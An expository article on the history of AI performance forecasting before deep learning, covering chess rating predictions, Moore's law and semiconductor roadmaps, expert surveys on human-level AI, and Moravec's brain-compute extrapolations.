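# Forecasts of AI performance before deep learning, and why there were so few

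## What is a forecast of AI performance?

A forecast of AI performance is a prediction of how well an AI system will do on a stated measure by a stated date. For example, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) predicted in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that the successor to their chess computer Deep Thought, due in 1992, would play at a rating of 3400 if the observed relation between speed and strength held. In 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good made a different kind of prediction, that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years (cited in Muehlhauser, 2016). Kurzweil (2001) predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a thousand dollars would buy 20 million billion calculations per second by about 2023.

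Only the chess prediction is a *performance forecast*. It gives a score, a scale and a date, so anyone could have checked along the way whether chess machines were improving fast enough. Good's is an *arrival-date forecast*, which gives the year of a milestone but not the performance expected before then. An observer in 1980 therefore had no way to tell whether Good's prediction was on course. Kurzweil's is a *hardware forecast*, which covers the speed, cost or capacity of computers but not what programs will do with them. Kurzweil chose his figure because he thought it matched the capacity of a human brain, but he also called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human levels of ability.

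Most well-known arrival-date forecasts concern human-level AI, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, so two forecasters can name the same year and still disagree about what will arrive. Good's machine had to beat everybody at everything, while a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser describes asked computer scientists about systems with intelligence at the "adult human level", a less demanding standard.

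### What a performance forecast needs

A forecaster of AI performance needs a measure that stays the same over the years, a series of past scores on it, and a model that links those scores to time or to inputs such as training data or compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a program). Someone also has to write down a rule for deciding, once the target date has passed, whether the forecast came true.

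Chess had an unusually good measure in the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1971. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the formula behind it. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player can expect this share of the points in a series of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score just under 76 percent of the points available in their games, and a player rated 500 above about 95 percent. Hsu and colleagues put their future machine about 500 points above the highest rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so they were forecasting that it would score about 95 points in a hundred games against Kasparov at his best. The scale has faults. Regan mentions drift between the international ratings and those of national federations, and unproven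 suspicions of inflation. Still, a rating of 2500 meant grandmaster strength in both 1980 and 2010.

Few other fields had such a steady measure. A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, but organisers of AI contests often change the test. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The contest problems changed substantially from one round to the next, so she looked for problems that were reused. But the organisers had published the old problems, and programmers could have tuned their solvers to them. Grace also warns that it is easier to measure how well a program recognises speech in one setting than to measure the range of settings in which it works, and that people improve what they can measure. A forecast can therefore be right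 about the score and still make the technology seem better than it is.

The series of past scores should be long and, ideally, not chosen because it looked impressive. Chess also meets this standard. The chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) runs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year, close to the fifty or so that Grace found over four decades. For other fields, Grace prefers competition results to histories compiled afterwards, since people tend to write up the areas where progress was fast. Extrapolating from one of those histories will usually overestimate future progress.

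Forecasters often left out the rule for settling a forecast, even though it could change the answer by decades. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), Phelps and Whitley took part in an internet chess newsgroup discussion about when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. One reader asked whether "defeat" meant winning a single game or a match, and answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another answered 1996 for a game and "never" for a match, arguing that no champion would agree to play a match once machines had begun to win. Whitley, who had copied the question word for word from a book, admitted he had been afraid somebody would ask what "defeat" meant.

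The forecast by Hsu and colleagues had the same problem. Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, asked the team, by then at IBM, why their machine had not reached the rating of 3200 that they had predicted for 1992. Murray Campbell replied that they had never predicted 3200 and that their article had contained some very careful qualifications. The article had given an even higher number, but only conditionally. It also assumed a machine that would examine a billion positions per second, and in 1996 Campbell spoke of 100 million. Nobody had said in 1990 how to judge the forecast if the hardware was not built in time, so one could call it wrong, because the date passed without such a machine, or untested, because the machine it assumed did not yet exist.

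### Why the choice of scale matters

Suppose a program that transcribes speech got 40 percent of words wrong in 2000, 20 percent in 2005 and 10 percent in 2010. Error rates often fall in this pattern.

| Year | Error | Fall in percentage points | Error as a share of the previous one | Base-2 logarithm of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40% | | | 5.32 |
| 2005 | 20% | 20 | one half | 4.32 |
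| 2010 | 10% | 10 | one half | 3.32 |

Measured in percentage points, progress is slowing, because the second five years brought half the gain of the first. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is steady. Three people can therefore read the same three numbers correctly and disagree about when the error will reach 1 percent. Someone who extends the logarithmic line expects 5 percent in 2015, 2.5 percent in 2020 and 1 percent around 2027. Someone who extends the latest rate of ten percentage points every five years expects 1 percent in mid-2014 and an error below zero soon afterwards. A third person, who notices that the gain has dropped from twenty points to ten, expects no further gain and concludes that the method will stay at 10 percent.

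Grace points out that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. She reports that several kinds of machine learning had "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", but their progress may not have been diminishing by other measures. Machine translation also appeared to have slowed in percentage accuracy, although a one-point gain at 90 percent accuracy arguably makes the software more useful than a one-point gain at 30 percent. Kurzweil shows the same effect by plotting the number of computers connected to the internet on two scales. On an ordinary scale, the internet seems to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s, while a logarithmic scale shows that it had been growing for years.

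The logarithmic reading isn't always the right one. If one answer in fifty in the official key is wrong, a flawless program will still show an error of 2 percent, so the line has to flatten before it reaches that level. To think that ratios will stay constant, a forecaster needs some reason from the task or from a record longer than three data points.

### How people build forecasts

The simplest method is extrapolation, which extends a measured trend beyond the last data point on the assumption that its shape will hold. In 1986, David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, did this with the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985, and his line reached world-champion level in 1994. Extrapolation is convenient because it requires no theory of why the trend exists, but without one the forecaster can't say what would make the trend stop.

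One can instead ask people who know the field. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave a year in which a program would be able to beat the world champion. In the 1993 newsgroup discussion, Whitley reported a mean of 2005, excluding those who had answered "never". Hsu said 1994, and Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the year his own graph gave. Experts can consider things that no graph contains, such as a weakness they have seen in the programs, but it is hard for outsiders to find out how they weighed them.

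The remaining method is to model the inputs. The forecaster works out how performance depends on an input such as computing speed or the amount of training data, predicts that input, and calculates the resulting score. The chess forecast of 3400 was made this way. Chess programs look ahead in half-moves, or plies, and Hsu and colleagues reported that each extra ply had added about 200 rating points. With a standard shortcut for skipping hopeless lines of play, each ply multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six. A machine a thousand times faster could therefore look about 3.9 plies further, since 6^3.9 is roughly 1,000. At 200 points per ply, that would add nearly 800 points to Deep Thought's rating at the time of about 2600, for a total of about 3400.

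An input model has an advantage over a trend plotted against time, because if the hardware arrives late, the forecaster can move the date and keep the relation between hardware and performance. But that relation may not hold outside the measured range. In the same year Hans Berliner, who had built a rival chess machine at the same university, concluded from experiments he ran with colleagues that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. Regan compares the two forecasts and remarks that the eventual machine, Deep Blue, fell between them. Inputs can also be hard to count. Grace notes that even when one person owns a chess program, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas come from others.

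After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions about computer chess and compared the educated guesses with two extrapolations, one based on the yearly gain in playing strength and the other on the number of positions examined per second. Hardly any other field of AI had enough old forecasts for such a comparison.

### Compute and Moore's law

People had more practice predicting computing speed than any other input to AI. The practice goes back to *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected chips with as many as 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, he had drawn a line through five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964, and it implied a doubling every year. One component in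 1959, doubled every year until 1975, gives 65,536. In 1975 he noted that the industry had kept to the projection, and he lowered his forecast for future growth to a doubling every two years.

That became Moore's law. Strictly, it describes the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use the name for the growth of computing power per dollar, which is what matters to somebody who wants to run a large program. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) charted this broader quantity from 1900 onwards, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) for $1,000 of computer. He found a millionfold increase between 1940 and 1980, which is also a doubling every two years. The law was accurate partly because the industry treated it as a target. Moravec writes that companies that fell behind lost business, and the museum calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy.

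By the end of the 1990s the chip industry had formalized this habit. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2005), written by experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, covered the next fifteen years and was fully revised every other year, with updates in between. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues reported 839 contributors to the 2001 edition. At an event documented by the National Academies, a speaker used the 1999 roadmap to project the cost of a transistor through 2014. The projected cost fell by roughly 18 percent a year, to about a twentieth of its original level after fifteen years.

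The ITRS experts were also responsible for maintaining their measure and replacing it when it stopped working. For decades the industry had set its pace by the "technology node", a single number based on the spacing of wires in memory chips. By 2005 processors and flash memory were shrinking on their own schedules, so the experts dropped the single number and began to track each product separately.

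### The shortage of performance forecasts

The 2000s and early 2010s matter most for the history of AI performance forecasts. Hardware roadmaps were then at their most elaborate, and AI researchers had accumulated scores from many years of contests. Earlier work, from Good's guesses to the chess forecasts of 1990, is background. The period ends around 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) began to win benchmarks in vision and speech. The year after, Grace noted only that some vision tasks had "recently seen faster progress".

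Forecasts from this period covered hardware far more than AI performance. An engineer in 2001 could look up the likely cost of a transistor in 2014, and Kurzweil was dating hardware milestones as far out as 2059. There was no comparable roadmap for how well a program would translate Chinese or find a face in a photograph, and few people published a forecast curve for any AI skill. Lack of data can't fully explain this, because Grace found usable records in six areas of computing. Go programs, for example, had improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, every year for three decades. But she was collecting these records in 2013, mainly to learn how fast an already intelligent machine might improve itself. Chess was the main exception to the shortage of forecasts, and Regan offers a practical reason. Designers had few opportunities to test a machine against the best humans, so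 they had to estimate its rating in advance. In most of AI, researchers compared this year's score with last year's and didn't project future scores.

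## What did experts predict when they were surveyed?

Organisers surveyed AI researchers about their expectations three times between 1964 and 1973. In two of these surveys, they asked when particular machines would arrive, such as a typewriter that could take dictation. Surveys about the long-term prospects of AI as a whole then seem to have stopped for about thirty years, though polls continued in a few narrow fields, including one of chess experts in 1989 and later ones of speech researchers. When the general surveys resumed in 2005, organisers mostly asked for a single date, for the arrival of human-level AI.

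### RAND's machine with an IQ above 150

The first of these surveys covered far more than AI. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts about the next fifty years of science, population, automation, space travel, war and weapons. They ran the study at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US government, using the Delphi method, which RAND had developed. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, then sees a summary of the group's answers and can revise their estimates in the next round. This was meant to stop people from following the majority or defending an opinion just because they had voiced it publicly.

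Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those, 42 worked for RAND or advised it. Each of the six panels went through four rounds, about two months apart, and returned 14.5 questionnaires per round on average. The forecasts about automation therefore come from roughly fifteen people.

The members of the automation panel first proposed developments themselves. Gordon and Helmer then asked each member how likely each development was to happen in each of several periods. They used the answers to work out the year by which each member thought the chance would reach 50 percent. For each development, they reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half.

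One proposal in the second round was that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The final list of 25 developments omits it but includes a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". To comprehend a test, the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Gordon and Helmer plotted the median forecast for this machine on a chart but did not print the year. Their written summaries include the machine in the world of 2000 but not in the world of 1984, so the median fell between those years. A minority expected the machine within twenty years because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then.

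This is close to a performance forecast, but the panel didn't say which IQ test it meant, and the choice matters at such a high score. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with about one in 1,100 when the standard deviation is 16, as on the Stanford–Binet test of the time. The panel also had no series of past machine scores to extend, so its members had to guess both how hard the test was and how fast machines would improve.

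Most of the other AI items had no score. The list included automated interpretation of medical symptoms, household robots, and cars that could steer themselves on automated highways. The median forecast for widespread use of automatic decision-making by managers was 1979, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1977 to 1997. The standard for translation was "correct grammar", which a program could meet while getting the meaning wrong. Gordon and Helmer described a 1984 in which translating machines improved communication around the world. In 1966, two years after the report, an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text or was about to. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for university translation projects.

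The wording of a question could move an answer by decades. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel about drugs that change personality, and the first median forecast was 2050. They suspected that the panelists had understood the question in different ways, so they rewrote it, and the median fell to 2000. After another rewrite, about four months after the first forecast, it was 1983. Gordon and Helmer said they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new wording, since the sample was small and its membership had also changed between rounds.

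### The surveys of 1972 and 1973

In 1972 Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to his field when they expected "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected them within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

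This was a forecast of an arrival date, with very wide brackets. By 1992 the most optimistic quarter of respondents had been proved wrong, but nobody could check the other answers for another thirty years. Michie doesn't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, so someone who thought 1990 slightly more likely than 2010 counts the same as someone who was sure of 1990.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute listed products that AI research might lead to. They asked experts when each would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable.

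The following year they described the study in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974). They had first taken 21 products to a workshop, where participants acted as consultants helping an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, choose what to make. The participants agreed that all the products shown in the article were feasible and would probably be available within fifteen years. Alongside the workshop, 41 AI experts took part in a three-round Delphi survey. The article gives the approximate dates they expected and describes what machines could already do.

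| Product | What machines could do in 1974 | Expected prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, face or fingerprint | Tell apart 50 to 100 categories | Late 1970s |
| Order taker that understands speech | Handle a catalogue of about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Medical diagnostician | Suggest a diagnosis from symptoms and test results that a person enters | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot with eye–hand coordination | Do repetitive jobs such as spot welding, without feedback | About 1980 |
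| Universal game player | Play champion-level checkers and class B chess, with a separate program for each game | By 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Answer a student's unexpected questions about the subject | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Transcribe 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |

The talking typewriter is the best forecast in the set. It was to work at the speed of normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist, so anyone could have tested a prototype in 1985 by timing it and checking its output against a correct transcript. The article also gives a starting point, a vocabulary of 50 to 100 separate words. In the mid-1980s IBM's experimental dictation system, Tangora, could handle thousands of words, an enormous improvement, but it fell short of the forecast because the speaker had to pause after each one. If the panel had also forecast vocabulary size and speaking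 speed for 1977 and 1980, observers could have seen much earlier which part of the problem was slowing progress.

The other products were harder to score. The robot tutor was supposed to teach almost as well as a human teacher, but there was no agreed scale for measuring that. The game player was supposed to play at every level from novice to master, which can be measured in chess, but it also had to learn a new game the way a human opponent would. Nobody had built such a machine by 1980, and it is hard to say how close anyone was.

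Firschein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours in total, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise. Modest specialists rated themselves too low and novices too high, so most people ended up as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers got too little weight. The organisers tried to correct for this but thought no method of doing so was fully valid.

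The survey questions were about machines that engineers could picture. Nearly all the predicted dates fell within about twelve years, so a respondent in mid-career could expect to find out who had been right.

### One date for human-level AI

Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on when human-level AI would arrive between Michie's survey and one in 2005. Individual forecasts were also rare. In the collection of published predictions he examined, only three date from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other, all based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser thinks many researchers had learned from the failed optimism of the 1960s to avoid the subject.

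In the 2005 survey, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge asked contributors to conferences on "converging technologies" (a mixture of nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science) when the computing power and scientific knowledge would exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The median answer was 2085. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The philosopher James Moor, who directed the conference, asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years", 41 percent chose "never", and the remaining 18 percent expected it sooner.

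In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, the branch of AI that tries to build machines with broad human-like abilities. They asked when a machine would reach four milestones, with a date for each of several levels of probability. The milestones were passing the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human), completing the third grade of primary school, doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond human level. They also asked how a large increase in funding would change the dates.

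Most of the 21 expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about the dates and even about the order of the milestones. They did not agree on whether a machine would reach third-grade level before it could do work worthy of a Nobel prize, so they must have had quite different pictures of how a machine would get there. A survey that asked for only one date would not show this disagreement. Because third grade is a level of performance, this survey came closer to a performance forecast than others of its time, but it had no milestone that a machine could partly achieve in 2009 and improve on in 2010.

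Two surveys from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford again asked about a single milestone, human-level machine intelligence. In one, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 participants at an Oxford conference in January 2011 for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching it, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

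Vincent Müller and Bostrom then put a similar question to four larger groups in 2012 and 2013. Their milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
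|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

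*(Years are medians.)*

Asking for three probabilities improved on Michie's brackets because respondents could say how unsure they were. But more than two thirds of the people invited didn't reply, and those who find the question silly are presumably less likely to answer it. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and people who work on human-level AI have usually decided already that it is worth working on. Of the four groups surveyed, this group also gave the earliest median date for an even chance of human-level AI.

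Experts surveyed in 2005 and 2006 answered 2085 or "never", while those surveyed a few years later answered 2040 or 2050. These answers don't show whether opinions had changed, because no group answered the same question twice. Each organiser asked different people about a different machine, and simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much more demanding standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical worker.

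### Hanson's question about past progress

Around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, began asking experienced researchers about past progress instead of asking for predictions. He asked what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. About a dozen people answered, typically saying 5 to 10 percent, and most had noticed no acceleration.

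Hanson extrapolated these answers linearly. If a subfield covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, the remaining 90 percent would take another 180 years. If it covered 5 percent, the rest would take 380 years. These estimates are much longer than the few decades predicted by people who answered the direct question at around the same time.

Hanson's question has two advantages. Researchers know more about the history of their own subfield than about the future of all AI, and the answer includes a rate of progress, which others can compare with the record. Its weakness is that "distance" has no agreed unit. The invented speech program from the previous section cut its error from 40 to 10 percent in ten years. If people make 5 percent errors, the program has covered 30 of the 35 percentage points that separated it from human level, or 86 percent. Counted in halvings of the error,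 it has covered two out of three, or 67 percent. In a subfield without even an error rate, researchers have to choose a scale by intuition and may not notice they have done so. The forecast also assumes that progress follows a straight line, which is wrong if progress speeds up or if one method turns out to help many subfields at once.

### The 95 published predictions

Instead of surveying experts, researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI*.

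To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the year given a 50 percent chance if there was one. For a group of experts, he used the median year. If the only date given was for AI above or below human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

These rules are reasonable, but they affect the results. Armstrong had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 1990, treating it as a range gives 2005, and treating it as an end date gives 2020. Wide ranges also produce odd results. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule converts to a prediction of 2229.

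Armstrong and Sotala found very little agreement. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 dates lay beyond 2100. But 36 percent of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. These came from 21 of the 62 predictions that they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 that they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One cynical explanation is that researchers choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong in time to matter. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

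They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. They could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory fit the predictions poorly.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. It suggested that expertise was worthless for predicting AI, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated it. In 2016 Grace, by then at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have one labelled "expert authority", which recorded how somebody had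 reached a prediction, and exactly 62 entries carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts, and they agreed that this was an error. An AI researcher who argued from a model would have counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could have counted as an expert.

AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation and found that researchers in artificial general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic people in each group and sixty or more among the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as the artificial general intelligence researchers, and people from other backgrounds were more pessimistic than AI researchers. The choice of whom to ask could therefore change the answer by decades, though these differences don't show that anyone was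 right. The cluster at 16 to 25 years remains after the correction, because the total of 34 predictions doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

Another problem with the collection is where its predictions came from. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of them into four categories. He counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", but that would bring the total to 75, so the 29 is probably a slip for 19. This would also agree with his remark that the first three categories cover about 70 percent of the predictions.

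The groups were also connected to the people who collected the predictions. MIRI, whose contractors did the searching, had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of its founders had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers would have found quite different forecasts. Kruel's interviews are a small survey, since he asked everyone roughly the same questions, but his respondents included a historian and a prize-winning mathematician as well as AI researchers.

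Some famous predictions may not be genuine. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach as an example of the belief that AI was imminent. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser finds many other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot crossing crevices on the moon, though the actual robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

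### Could anyone check the answers?

Drawing on psychological research, Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts tend to judge well. Experts do better when a task is repeated, when it can be split into smaller problems, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Predicting the arrival of human-level AI meets hardly any of these conditions. The arrival will happen at most once, and most respondents will have retired before they learn the result.

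Surveys that asked for probabilities were especially hard to check. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom saw a 10 percent chance that the machine would exist by 2022, so its absence then was the expected result. The median forecast for 2040 was even odds, so neither outcome would be surprising. The machine's absence would begin to count seriously against the forecast only after 2075, though an early arrival would be more informative.

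The organisers could also have asked for intermediate scores. By 2012 there were yearly contests in speech recognition, translation and computer vision, so they could have asked respondents to predict the winning error rate in 2014 and checked the answers two years later. By repeating the question, they could have learned which respondents forecast well, and perhaps given more weight to those people's views about the distant future. Skill at two-year forecasts may not carry over to forty-year ones, but it would have been some evidence of whose long-range forecasts to trust, and the surveys provided almost none.

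Predictions with nearer dates can be checked sooner, as some of Kurzweil's have been. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made many predictions for the following decades, and Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the ones that had come due. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Both findings are useful for judging him as a forecaster, and nobody could have learned them from his date for human-level AI.

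The surveys measured opinion, and the disagreement among respondents is informative. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions probably don't come from the training. The median of 2040 therefore deserves less trust than the combined judgement of 170 specialists might seem to. It might still have been a better guess than any individual's, but the respondents had no way to check their predictions and improve, whereas the chess experts polled in 1989 had their answer after eight years.

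## How were hardware trends turned into dates for human-level AI?

Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all by Moravec or Waltz. They extended trends in computing power to the date when computers would match the brain's estimated computing power. Their predictions seem to have had little to do with the AI boom of the 1980s, when companies were investing in expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow field.

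The method has three steps. The forecaster estimates how much computing it would take to match a human brain, charts how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and extends the line until it reaches the figure for the brain. If a machine now performs *C* operations per second, the brain needs *B*, and computing power doubles every *d* years, the number of years to wait is

*d* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

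The result is a date for hardware, so the forecaster still has to explain where the software will come from.

An early version of the method failed because it used a poor estimate of the brain's capacity. In a 1961 article, G. Harry Stine credited the brain with four billion "neural circuits" and expected computers to have as many by 1970. In *PREDICTION*, a 1996 mailing list post, Sullivan called that figure "pure guesswork". On Stine's other curves, vehicles would approach infinite speed by 1982, and by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

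### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for a part of the brain that engineers had already imitated. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

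1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS assumes that every part of the brain does about as much useful work for its size as the retina does, and that the software is very efficient. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without imitating each cell.

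Moravec found some support for his figure of 100 million MIPS in a separate estimate of the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so that much memory again corresponds to about 100 million MIPS. But Moravec had only assumed that a synapse stores one byte, so the agreement is weak evidence.

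Moravec's figures imply that a cheap computer did 1,000 MIPS in about 1999. Reaching 100 million MIPS, a 100,000-fold increase, would take 16.6 doublings. Moravec reported that the doubling time had shrunk from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. At one doubling a year, cheap computers would reach that speed by 2016, after about 17 years. At one every 18 months, they would reach it by 2024, after 25 years. Moravec allowed a little more time and expected home computers of this power before 2030.

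The date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's figure was a hundred times too low, computers need another 6.6 doublings, which adds only 7 to 10 years. This is why a forecaster could name a decade while admitting to knowing little about the brain. The growth rate matters much more. If computing power doubled only every three years, the original 16.6 doublings would take about 50 years.

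In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later he had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, but he also thought hardware was improving faster, which offset the increase, so his date for cheap computers was no later.

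Many engineers doubted that the growth would last. Moravec replied that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, when chip features were about 3 micrometres wide and experts listed the physical problems that would soon stop progress. Manufacturers solved those problems, often with techniques that had existed in laboratories for years. That record was a good reason to distrust the new warnings of 1996, but it couldn't show that manufacturers would sustain a doubling every 12 months for another two decades.

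### Was Deep Blue a good test of the estimate?

Moravec used Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine examined 200 million positions per second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, or about 3 percent of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 3 percent of his brain's power to chess, and concluded that Deep Blue's win supported the retina calculation.

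The weakness of this check is that nobody had measured how much of his brain's power Kasparov was using. If Deep Blue had needed only 100,000 MIPS, Moravec could have said just as plausibly that Kasparov played with a thousandth of his brain's power. The fraction is far smaller for arithmetic, since Moravec rated people's ability to do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one part in 10^14 of the power he credited to their brains. The fraction therefore depends mostly on how well a task suits a human brain.

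Chess matches could have counted against the estimate only if a machine with far more than 100 million MIPS had kept losing to Kasparov. That would have suggested the estimate was too low, although critics could also have blamed the program.

Better software changes the ratio too. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions per second, one twenty-fifth as many as Deep Blue. Scaling Moravec's figure by the number of positions would mean that Kramnik was playing with about a tenth of a percent of his brain's power. The lower figure probably reflects improvements in software since Deep Blue's match nine years earlier, not a decline in how well world champions used their brains.

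### How far apart were the estimates of the brain?

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom treated Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

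Kurzweil made a similar calculation with different inputs. In *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), a speech he gave in 1995, he assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10^16.

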